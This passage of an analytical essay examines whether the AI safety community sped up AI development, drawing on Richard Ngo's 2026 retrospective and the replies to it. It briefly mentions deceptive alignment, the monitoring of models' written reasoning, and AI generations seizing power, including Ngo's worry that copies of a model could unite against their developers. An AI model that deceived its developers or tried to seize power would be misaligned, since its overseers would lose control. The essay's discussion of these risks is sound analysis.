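Others shared that confidence. Radford and Sutskever were mainly responsible for GPT-1. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2019 essay that general methods that use more computing power usually work best in the long run. Any company could read the essay, though few acted on it right away.

### Could it only have been OpenAI?

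Karen Hao takes the opposite view in *Empire of AI*. She writes that everything OpenAI did was "the opposite of inevitable". In her account, the huge costs of its models and the race to scale them up could only have come from OpenAI, with its billionaire founders, its unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. She also argues that OpenAI used the supposed inevitability of AGI as an excuse. If AGI was coming anyway, the company could say it had to build ever stronger models to prepare the world for them.

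In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj quotes some of her best evidence. Many OpenAI researchers doubted that Amodei's plan to train GPT-3 on 10,000 processors would work, and some preferred to scale up gradually because that would be more scientific and predictable. If even OpenAI's staff hesitated, another company might well have waited.

Ngo thinks Hao is wrong that only OpenAI could have produced large language models. In Ngo's view, she gives too little weight to Moore's law, the long-running tendency of chips to hold more transistors and so to give more computing for the same money. As computing gets cheaper, a cautious company can afford a model that only a daring one would have paid for in 2020.

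A rough calculation illustrates the possible delay. Suppose the cost of training a given model halves every h years, and the most eager company will pay k times as much as the next one. The next company can then afford the model h × log₂(k) years after the first. If the cost halves every two years and the next company will pay an eighth as much, the delay is three halvings, or six years. If it will pay half as much, the delay is two years. These numbers are invented. Better algorithms would shorten the delay, but chips might have improved more slowly without the demand that ChatGPT created, which would lengthen it.

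Ngo's objection rebuts the claim that nobody else could ever have done it, but it is compatible with a delay of several years. Hao was also writing about the cost and intensity of the race, not just whether the models would exist. If Google had slowly improved its own chatbots, there might have been large language models without several companies spending everything they could raise to get ahead.

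### A break-even test

Bergal and the commenter who called the record negative disagree about quantities that neither of them stated. In a simple illustrative test, they would need to know by how many years the movement brought dangerous AI forward (A), how much one extra year would have reduced the risk of catastrophe (r), and how much the movement's work did reduce it (B). The movement did net harm if A × r is greater than B.

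Suppose each extra year would have removed one percentage point of risk, and the movement's research, warnings and policy work removed two. If the movement accelerated AGI by three years, it added three points and removed two, so it did net harm. It would break even at two years and do net good at anything less.

Insiders have estimated A, but their estimates cover very different things. The last column below uses an invented figure of one point a year.

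| Acceleration | Who suggested it, and for what | Risk added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | Christiano's upper figure for ChatGPT | 0.08 points |
| 16 weeks | Habryka's upper figure for ChatGPT | 0.31 points |
| 5 years | A LessWrong commenter in 2023, for everything the community had done | 5 points |
| More than 10 years | Another commenter's memory of Habryka's view at the time | More than 10 points |

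A modest amount of useful safety work would offset the effect if the figures for ChatGPT are close to the whole of it. If the larger figures are right, the movement would need to have reduced the risk by five or ten percentage points, which is a large claim for a field whose methods nobody has yet tried on a system much smarter than people.

There is far less evidence for the other two quantities. In their exchange, Bergal, Habryka and the commenter they were answering gave no figure for either. Ngo declines to give any because he doubts that anyone can judge such counterfactuals reliably. One reader of *What just happened?* wanted someone to calculate the harm of speeding up the race "using numbers instead of just vibes". The break-even ratio from MATS comes closest, since it compares the good one researcher does with the harm another does, but it is also a personal judgement.

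Even with good numbers, the test would be hard to apply, because the value of an extra year depends on who is there to use it. Bergal's remark about facing the risks blindly is best read as a claim about r. Without the movement, few people would be working on AI risk, so an extra year might remove only 0.2 points instead of one. Three extra years would then remove 0.6 points, less than the two that the movement's work removed. If the overhang argument is right, r could even be negative for some years. A critic can answer that governments and universities also learn with time, and that researchers in a slower field might have become worried on their own.

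The test also leaves out the harm of adding rivals, which doesn't depend on dates.

### When the replacements think alike

Replaceability is a poor excuse when the likely replacements would use it too. Ngo makes this point about ChatGPT. He expects its developers reasoned that someone else would release such a product if they didn't. But the people most likely to do so were also researchers who said they cared about alignment, and they were reasoning the same way. Ngo calls this "a colossal coordination failure within the community".

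Suppose three safety-minded researchers could each make the same advance in 2020, and an outsider would otherwise make it in 2023. If only one of them drops out, the other two can still make it in 2020, so their individual effects add up to zero. Together, though, they brought the advance forward by three years.

Economists have a standard way of dividing up such joint effects, the Shapley value. If the three joined the field in a random order, whoever came first would bring the advance forward by three years, and the others would change nothing. Each has a one-in-three chance of coming first, so each is credited with one year. This is a convention for sharing responsibility and doesn't measure what any one of them caused, but the shares do add up to the full three years.

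How much this matters depends on when an outsider would have taken the same step. The community's excuse that someone else would have done it anyway is weak for DeepMind's first funding and for RLHF, because most of the obvious replacements came from its own circle. The excuse is stronger for chatbots, because Google already had one.

### Counting credit and blame alike

A commenter under Ngo's essay said that people can only conclude that speeding everything up makes it safer through "a kind of accounting fraud", in which they assume that the good effects of their actions would not have happened otherwise but the bad effects would have. Someone else called this ungenerous and said that counterfactual accounting can support either side.

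The same counterfactual test applies to Bergal's reply. If Google would have built powerful AI without the safety community, other people might have started to worry about it without the community too. Films had shown computers turning on people since at least *2001: A Space Odyssey* in 1968. Companies also have commercial reasons to find out why their models misbehave, so they would have paid for some safety research anyway.

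Bergal's essay includes a case where the safety community's claim to credit looks fairly solid. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He later went through MATS and concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. He thought nobody was testing for it, so he founded Apollo Research to do so. If someone else would have founded a similar group a year later, the community should claim credit for one year of Apollo's work, just as it should accept blame only for the time DeepMind would have lost without its help.

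Critics can make the opposite mistake by blaming the community for all three labs, on the grounds that its ideas inspired them, while dismissing the safety institutes and research groups as things that would have appeared anyway.

Even with consistent accounting, the result depends on what the movement is compared with. Bergal compares it with a world that never had one. Many of its critics have in mind a movement that did the research and gave the warnings but never helped to start a lab. Both sides could be right. In the earlier example, the movement's work removed two points of risk and one year of acceleration added one. That is one point better than having no movement, but it would have been two points better if the movement had stayed away from the labs.

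Habryka came close to this himself. His main complaint was that some capacity-building undermines the rest, so some of it is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. As a rough guide, he asked whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for building stronger AI or gaining power, or to places that reward them for helping others understand what is going on. On that view, a single verdict on the whole movement is of little use.

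But one kind may not have been possible without the other. Legg worried about AGI and helped found a company to build it. A movement quiet enough to avoid inspiring founders might also have failed to inspire many safety researchers.

### Steps not taken

An idea that somebody decided not to publish is harder for historians to find than a grant or an introduction, because it usually leaves no trace. In the comments on Ngo's essay, a member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague described a retreat in early 2023. The group discussed giving language models a scratchpad for working through problems, and building software around a model that lets it act on its own. These looked like easy ways to make models more powerful, so the group wrote nothing about them and went back to theory. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken", the commenter wrote. The group might have become larger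 and better known if it had pursued those ideas. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and raising money for the next couple of years.

Ngo gives two other examples. MIRI made its research secret by default because it feared some of the work would advance capabilities. An independent researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to reason in steps before it answers) more than a year before it became popular. As Ngo understands it, she didn't publicise it widely because she worried about speeding up AI.

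If there are many such cases, judging the community by its visible actions overstates its overall effect on the pace of AI. But restraint, like action, has to be compared with what would have happened otherwise. Chain-of-thought prompting became popular anyway, so one researcher's silence delayed it by a year or so at most, and probably less, since others may have found it independently.

Claims of restraint are also easy to make up. One reader suggested that people who hold back an idea could write it down and post a hash of the document, a short code computed from its text. If they released the document years later, anyone could check that it matched the code. Someone who had considered this replied that showing that an idea is good takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, too much work for something one has decided not to pursue. Another guessed that having the idea is only a small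 part of making an advance.

### Leo Szilard's two plans

henryaj compares the effective altruists who worked on AI with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. Szilard kept the idea from most other scientists, filed a patent application the following year, and later urged colleagues not to spread such findings. When it seemed that Germany was working on a bomb, he pressed the American government to build one first. In henryaj's view, the people worried about AI should perhaps have started by trying to keep ideas from spreading, as Szilard did, instead of going straight to trying to build AI before others did.

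henryaj himself sees one big difference. Szilard thought he had a rival, but it isn't obvious that anyone else was about to spend millions on training language models, or even wanted to. OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind, but DeepMind was paying little attention to language models when Amodei scaled up GPT-2. The American labs also hoped to stay ahead of China. But a Chinese lab has now released an open model that is reportedly almost as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and much cheaper. henryaj thinks it just as likely that the American effort set off the race, though he admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

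Szilard feared a German bomb but didn't know that one was coming, and Germany ended the war nowhere near having one. His second plan was therefore a race against a rival that had largely dropped out, which makes it a poor model for justifying a race by pointing to a competitor.

His first plan also failed, because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published results in 1939 suggesting that a chain reaction was possible, although Szilard had asked them not to. Such a plan fails if even one capable group refuses to keep quiet, and AI had many capable groups. The AI safety community had no control over Google, which published the transformer for anyone to use. The community could have withheld only its own members' findings, mainly how well language models improve with size and how to train them with human feedback. How long that would have delayed the race depends on how soon Google or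 someone else would have tried the same things.

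## August 2026 onwards: Richard Ngo's retrospective and the answers to it

Richard Ngo thinks people can judge how the AI safety community behaved even though nobody knows how long it could have delayed the race by keeping its findings to itself. In August 2026 he began publishing a sequence of five posts about the last decade of AI alignment. The first covers the early rationalists and their later pursuit of prestige. The second, *What just happened?*, is his history of how alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic advanced AI capabilities. He planned three more, about the effort to win over mainstream machine learning researchers, why people were afraid to speak out, and how the community might repeat its mistakes.

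Ngo took part in some of what he describes. He left DeepMind in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, when he had less money and prestige than he has now, and joined OpenAI the following year. He claims little credit for later leaving OpenAI, because his main reasons were that a team there had dissolved and that he would have had much less freedom if he had stayed.

### How the plan went wrong

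According to Ngo, the community's stated plan was differential progress, but for a long time it guided little of what people did. MIRI's researchers asked what they would still be unable to solve if the problem were far simpler, and discouraged people from looking for direct uses of their work. The plan became more important as effective altruists gained influence in the field, because they wanted researchers to justify projects by their likely consequences.

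Ngo thinks this made it easy for people to fool themselves. To work out what difference a project will make, a researcher has to guess what everyone else will do, perhaps years ahead. Many guesses are plausible, and someone who wants an exciting job at a leading company can settle on a guess that favours taking the job.

Ngo sees the same flexibility in the overhang argument, which always relied on a shortage of something that no safety-minded person had yet decided to supply. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps". Some people in AI safety worked on getting American visas for AI researchers, and several told him they were considering starting a Europe-wide AI project because they liked European values.

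Ngo also mentions Situational Awareness, an investment fund that had just put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production. A former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team replied that he didn't think of the fund as AI safety people. Someone else pointed out that the fund's research director, Carl Shulman, had worked at MIRI from 2010 to 2013. The community looks much more responsible for the race if everything its former members do is counted as its doing, and Ngo never says exactly whose actions he counts.

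Ngo gives a deliberately simplified history of how people came to count more and more things as alignment work. In this version, MIRI worked directly on the hard parts of the problem, as did Christiano before he joined OpenAI. At OpenAI, Christiano worked on methods meant to make such research possible later. Amodei then built larger models, partly to help projects like Christiano's. Few people publicly questioned whether this would lead back to the original problem, and Amodei's reputation for caring about alignment helped him build Anthropic.

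Ngo blames that silence on fear of criticising powerful people, and on a habit of assuming that bad arguments are honest mistakes. He uses the name "pragmatic alignment" for the people who justified their work by its consequences and almost never objected when others misused such arguments.

A reader who had worked in DeepMind's communications and policy department from 2018 supplied some of the best evidence for Ngo's claim that people kept quiet. The department told researchers that, if asked whether AI could threaten human survival, they should say that such alarm came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design. Changing the policy took months of internal lobbying. The resistance came mainly from middle managers who did not realise that AGI might be near, rather than from the top. This account also suggests a simpler reason for the silence than the community's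 excessive charity, which is that DeepMind wanted to avoid bad press.

Some people did object, including the former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, who objected over WebGPT. His main conclusion from Ngo's essay was that he had been right. But he raised his objections with colleagues, so outsiders deciding whether to trust OpenAI could not hear them.

### Pessimization and the slippery slope

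Ngo uses "pessimization" to mean producing the opposite of one's stated goal. People can pessimize something by steadily making it worse, even if they don't bring about the worst possible result, just as they can optimise something without making it perfect.

Ngo thinks one common cause is "jumping down the slippery slope". People decide an outcome is so inevitable that contributing to it hardly matters, and then become one of the main forces bringing it about. His chief example is Altman's 2015 email to Musk, in which Altman went from claiming that nobody could stop AI to proposing to build it before Google did. One reader thought this was a poor example because Altman had simply seen an opportunity to gain power. If so, Altman made no error of reasoning, at least by his own standards.

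Another reader admitted having made the mistake but asked how far people should go to avoid it. The reader didn't think they should refuse to use ChatGPT, or stop talking about superintelligence in case it attracts investors, but wanted a principle that would explain why not. Someone replied that the answers were obvious to a five-year-old: tell the truth, and don't found companies that make AI more powerful. This advice addresses founding a company, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to study a dangerous model at an existing company.

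Ngo is confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they set out to do cannot be trusted with great power, and neither can a community that fails to hold them to account. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. Similarly, clients have reason to leave a fund manager who promises to buy bonds and then buys shares, even if the shares go up.

He thinks alignment researchers take their effect on the world more seriously than any other community of their size, so he expects more of them and hopes some will learn from what happened. He does not think they are worse than other powerful groups.

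### What Ngo admits and what he recommends

While preparing the essay, Ngo reread an old post by Adam Shimi, one of the few pre-ChatGPT discussions of the community's unwillingness to criticise AI companies. He found that he had given it a strong downvote, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and was horrified at how sycophantic he had been. He also says that he joined OpenAI in large part because he was attracted to power, and that he did no better than Christiano at criticising the company while he worked there.

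Ngo's account of Altman helps explain how this happened. He remembers Altman arguing in person in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce an overhang. Ngo says he flinched from the thought that he might have to stop taking Altman at his word. Altman's voice and manner seemed so sincere that people explained away things that didn't fit. These admissions make Ngo a more credible witness to the fear inside OpenAI, but they are weaker evidence about other people's motives, which he often has to infer from what those people built.

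He now thinks the community should stop using "alignment research" as a rallying cry, although he still considers alignment a real and extremely important problem. He wants people to treat claims about small, clever improvements to the race as they would treat an investor who calls the market a bubble but promises to sell before it bursts. The investor might be right, but is also making the bubble bigger.

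Ngo recommends that people choose as if they were deciding for many others as well as themselves. Someone who did this would be much less likely to join an unethical company to limit the harm it does. He also wants people to state publicly which beliefs an important decision depends on, and to admit when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. If Amodei had said publicly that Anthropic would not advance capabilities, his employees and the wider community could have reacted when he changed course. Ngo wrote that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the change.

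Finally, he wants people to judge integrity by whether someone will give up money, prestige or power, or criticise powerful people when few others will. He thinks the community has paid too much attention to charitable donations and veganism, which are evidence of altruism but not of honesty, as Bankman-Fried showed. One of the few people he praises is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then warned the public about it.

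He would also like the people who shaped the field to write honest accounts of what they got right and wrong. He names Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Shulman among those who have not. He gives Christiano some credit for his essay on RLHF, though he finds it defensive. Irving has come closest, in a post about why he left industry for the British government's AI Security Institute. He wrote that safety work inside companies also speeds up AI. He admitted discomfort more than error, since he thought the arguments for doing the work anyway were often correct but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

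### Marks asks for proof of harm

Sam Marks of Anthropic, the sort of person Ngo would like to persuade to do something else, gave the most useful reply. Marks read the account of Christiano's choices and thought he would have made the same ones. He accepted that he should change what he does if people like Christiano had made things worse, but he did not think Ngo had shown that they had.

In the comments on *What just happened?*, Marks listed several ways the situation could be worse. Today's models could do a great deal of damage, but they mostly don't. They usually write out their reasoning in ordinary language, so people can monitor it. They can also help with work that nobody can score automatically, such as investigating why another AI misbehaved. Marks credited much of this to the decision to build AI from language models. He also thought almost any progress on alignment would speed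 up AI commercially, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. He therefore did not consider it decisive that RLHF had sped up AI commercially.

Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than he expected, but he attributed most of this to luck. He said he could not answer the larger question because it would require judging counterfactuals that he thinks nobody can judge reliably, so Marks did not get the comparison he had asked for. This leaves the argument lopsided, because it is easier for Ngo to trace who helped build ChatGPT than for anyone to trace a disaster that didn't happen.

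Another reader thought Marks was comparing the present with an impossible world, in which companies released badly behaved models just as quickly. A company that cannot control its model has trouble selling it without facing lawsuits and regulation, so it has less money to build the next one. If alignment research removed that obstacle, some of the good behaviour Marks credits to it had the drawback of speeding up progress.

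Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team made a related argument, using Wei Dai's distinction between alignment problems that companies can see and harder ones that they overlook. He argued that companies will eventually work on the visible problems that hurt their business, so solving those early may gain no extra time for the harder ones. Arnold thought safety work that is useful to companies was probably worse than useless unless somebody could give a specific reason to think otherwise.

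A commenter objected that companies may spend money on a problem that isn't obvious enough to make the whole world stop until somebody solves it. Early work on such a problem could still matter, the commenter argued, if AI would otherwise reach a dangerous level before companies had finished. But the commenter agreed with a milder version of Arnold's argument, that safety researchers make less difference when they work on problems companies already want to solve.

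### The First World War comparison

Ngo compared the situation in AI to the years before the First World War, when leaders in each country could give sensible reasons for building up their forces, such as catching up with a rival, but together were preparing a catastrophe. He said that anyone who looks for the most important turning points in AI usually finds a person with a "SAFETY" banner above their desk who can fluently explain how their work is reducing the danger.

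Marks thought this applied mainly to people who want their own company to win. Others might resemble medics, who wish the war would end but treat the wounded. He also offered a less comfortable comparison, to engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing this also makes their army more effective.

Ngo liked the second comparison and extended it by imagining a group in 1905 that foresees the war and warns people about modern weapons. Its warnings inspire several governments to set up weapons laboratories. Some of the group's leaders join these laboratories to work on accuracy, and their success attracts enormous investment. Newcomers who want to prevent war now routinely go into weapons design. By then the group contains sincere people, people who are fooling themselves and people who are lying, and it cannot tell them apart.

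The story explains how a movement could lose its way even if most of its members meant well. It cannot show that this happened to the AI safety community, because Ngo builds the bad result into the example. To apply it, somebody would still have to answer Marks's question of whether the safety gained was worth the acceleration.

Marks suggested that if he would be glad for every AI developer to have his results, he probably isn't working mainly to put Anthropic ahead. But he admitted that he publishes less than he used to, because much of his work is too mundane to publish and some of it involves company secrets. Some would also make models more valuable, and he said that to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about winning the commercial race or worry about speeding up competitors. Ngo replied that people who design weapons would have the same trouble.

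Ngo and Marks also disagreed about the plan Marks is working on, to develop AI in safe steps. Each generation must be unable or unwilling to seize power, and must help researchers make the next generation safe. Ngo objected that nobody can measure how close a system is to seizing power, so a company could believe the plan was working until it suddenly failed. He compared the developers to British governors of India, who were vastly outnumbered and could rule only while their subjects remained divided. Copies of one AI model might unite much more easily than those subjects.

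Marks defended his own work, but his career advice partly supports the critics. He thought it very unlikely that someone who wants to improve the world should help a favourite AI company move faster. He instead recommended working on safety teams, at government institutes or at independent evaluators such as METR. He also thought that gaining political influence within a company was a weak reason for safety-minded people to work there. Gaining influence at OpenAI was one of the main reasons Open Philanthropy gave for its grant to the company.

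### What counts as the opposite of the aim?

A reader called Lukas challenged the word "pessimization". He argued that the people Ngo criticises mostly thought acceleration was bad but their work had other benefits, so Ngo would have to compare the harm with the benefits to show that they failed by their own standards. He also thought that "pessimizing" a goal should mean leaving it worse off than doing nothing would have. He suspected that the community as a whole had advanced alignment by that measure.

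Another reader, Tom, suggested the narrower charge that the community had said it would advance alignment faster than capabilities, but many of its members then went to work on capabilities. He expected that alignment would be further along at today's level of AI if they had refused. He agreed with Lukas that alignment probably wouldn't be in a better state if the whole community had never existed.

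An invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose that when AI reaches a certain level, researchers would have 10 units of alignment knowledge if the community had never existed, 15 with the actual community, and 25 if all its members had kept working on alignment. The community has then added 5 units but fallen 10 short of what it could have done. Ngo's word fits the people who mainly advanced capabilities better than it fits the community as a whole.

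Ngo answered that the size of the harm was not his main concern. He wanted people to treat an argument that depends on a very uncertain counterfactual as a rationalisation, unless whoever makes it has shown a lot of integrity, for instance by calling out a boss's harmful research. Lukas agreed that people probably rationalise quite often, but he saw no good alternative to reasoning about what would otherwise happen. He feared that Ngo's rule would make the community too conformist and exclude useful work.

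This is a disagreement about how to judge reasoning, and no discovery about the history of ChatGPT would settle it. But Marks and Ngo disagree partly about facts. They could learn more about whether alignment work made companies release models sooner, or whether today's models would behave worse without it. Ngo tends to move from these factual questions to questions about character, where his case is stronger. But that doesn't give a reader deciding whether to quit an alignment job an estimate of the good or harm the job does.

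Rules may not prevent self-deception either. A reader pointed out that people can choose a convenient interpretation of integrity just as easily as a convenient forecast. Some think honesty forbids only lying, while others think it requires them to volunteer every important fact. One reply in defense of rules was that a community finds it harder to change its principles than its predictions, so people who rewrite their principles are easier to notice. That seems a real advantage, provided the community writes its principles down before anyone is tempted.

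### Was there a better course?

Wei Dai, who had refused to invest in Anthropic, thought Ngo was too kind to the early rationalists. Ngo calls their community "a beacon of intellectual clarity", but Dai pointed out that MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. He added that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, the money would have funded that attempt. He thinks people are very bad at strategy and philosophy, and that the community's mistakes did not begin with its pursuit of money and prestige.

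Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai cited MIRI's statements from around 2013, the lack of a clear retraction, and a conversation in which Jessica Taylor told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. He acknowledged that by 2016 MIRI was aiming for a more limited system to carry out one decisive task. Ngo replied that MIRI's researchers meant to understand how intelligent agents work before they built one, so they would at least do little harm if they never reached that understanding.

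MIRI failed without building a dangerous AI, which gives Ngo some support. But its small budget and lack of success may explain this as much as its caution does. Dai's objection also weakens Ngo's hope that more integrity would fix the problem, since honest people can carry out a bad plan.

Some readers also doubted Ngo's alternative, which is for researchers to seek deep scientific understanding. He most admires agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and decide. One reader, who had contributed an important result to that field, said it had little connection with the AI that companies are now building. Another said that a real breakthrough in understanding intelligence would presumably make AI more capable as well. Ngo accepted that he still had to explain why such a breakthrough would help alignment more than capabilities.

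Another reader suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI was weak. Drawing attention to AGI was also bound to inspire some people to build it. If so, a community that tried equally hard at both would have made much more progress on capabilities, and perhaps no course would have achieved a much better ratio of alignment to capabilities progress. This is the best defence against the claim that the community chose badly. It is a weaker excuse for people who described capabilities work as alignment, because the harder alignment was, the more it mattered to be clear about who was working on it.

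### Who can afford integrity?

Jan Kulveit, of the Prague group that kept quiet about its ideas for improving language models, thought Ngo had underestimated how hard his advice would be to follow. His example was Kokotajlo, who might never have joined OpenAI if he had been wiser. But then hardly anyone would have noticed him, since people listened to his warnings partly because he had worked there. Ngo's examples of integrity therefore tend to be people who first did something he advises against.

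A reader called John replied that he could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job, but cared much more about not dying. Kulveit believed him, and said he knew perhaps tens of people who could resist in that way. He thought most others would never consciously decide to risk everyone's life for money, but their beliefs would shift until the well-paid job seemed harmless or even helpful. He thought being clever would only help them find better justifications. He preferred changing the incentives to relying on people to turn down the money.

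Ngo said he was not trying to reform the whole community. He hopes to influence a small group, like the early rationalists, whose members would credit people for turning down jobs or holding back discoveries. He also acknowledged that he recommends sacrifice from a comfortable position, having gained money and prestige from OpenAI, and that this should make people more sceptical of him. He makes a similar concession in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, where he says academic freedom is harder for younger and less wealthy researchers to exercise.

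The critic Ben Hoffman is a good test of Kulveit's argument. Ngo thinks the community needed somebody to make his points five to ten years earlier, and says Hoffman basically did. Hoffman, who never had the authority of a job at a leading laboratory, attacked the OpenAI grant in 2017. Ngo admits that the wider community gave Hoffman little attention.

Ngo's advice to choose on behalf of many people can also lead to the opposite of his conclusion. One reader made the familiar argument that if everyone who fears AI refuses to build it, only people without such fears will. Another noticed that this argument follows Ngo's principle. People who imagine that many others will act as they do still have to predict whether the companies would slow down or carry on without them.

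### Did the community ever have enough power?

A separate reply, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, questions whether a more courageous community could have stopped the race. It considers what would have happened if the community had pressed OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to agree on a point at which all three would pause. The companies' actual policies did not match. OpenAI's promise to help a safety-conscious rival would typically take effect once the rival had a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years. DeepMind's rules allowed it to consider whether competitors had already released similar models.

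Even a firm agreement among the three might not have been enough. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, a model that Meta gave away in July 2024 scored only one point below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later, a model from Musk's xAI matched OpenAI's o3. The community would have had to persuade Meta and xAI to join, or deprive them of computing power, staff or money.

The author also lists six struggles over OpenAI's direction, including the departures of Musk and Amodei and the failed attempt to remove Altman, and counts only two as wins for people concerned about safety. If these people need half of a company's staff to win such a struggle and have 5%, they may do better to recruit supporters than to start one. The author suggests pledges that take effect only when enough people have signed, so that nobody has to take the risk alone.

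This is a strong objection to the idea that the community could have controlled the whole industry, but a weaker one to Ngo's complaint about what its members did themselves. Amodei could have kept GPT-3 smaller without xAI's permission, and Irving could have declined to urge DeepMind to catch up, though it is unclear whether their restraint would have made a lasting difference.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* also disputes some of Ngo's warnings about the future. Ngo thinks the community is now making four familiar mistakes: trying to convince the American government to take AGI much more seriously, doing alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research, trusting Anthropic too much, and giving up clear thinking about politics to conform. The reply expresses some sympathy with the complaints about research and politics but argues that the government may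 be one of the few ways to restrain companies such as xAI. The government could also decide to join the race, as governments did in Ngo's story about weapons.

### September 2026

The argument soon reached people deciding whether to join or leave a company. On September 9 someone cited *What just happened?* in a comment on the LessWrong post "Dear God, Please Do Not Resign In Protest". The next day someone cited it in the discussion of a personal statement about joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

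Kulveit gives the example of Kokotajlo, who gained a larger audience by leaving OpenAI. But a researcher who resigns also gives up whatever influence they had inside the company. Marks expects that influence to shrink quickly as AI does more of the research, and he says pressure from employees has not been a big factor in Anthropic's leaders' decisions. If he is right, staying to keep that influence will become harder to justify.

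The board seat resembles the one Karnofsky took in 2017. OpenAI's nonprofit no longer manages the company, but it kept the right to intervene on safety and security, so a director who cares about those subjects could still do some good. Ngo's advice to state one's reasons publicly would be especially useful here. A new director could say in advance what they expect to change at OpenAI and what would make them resign, so outsiders could later check whether the seat was worth taking.
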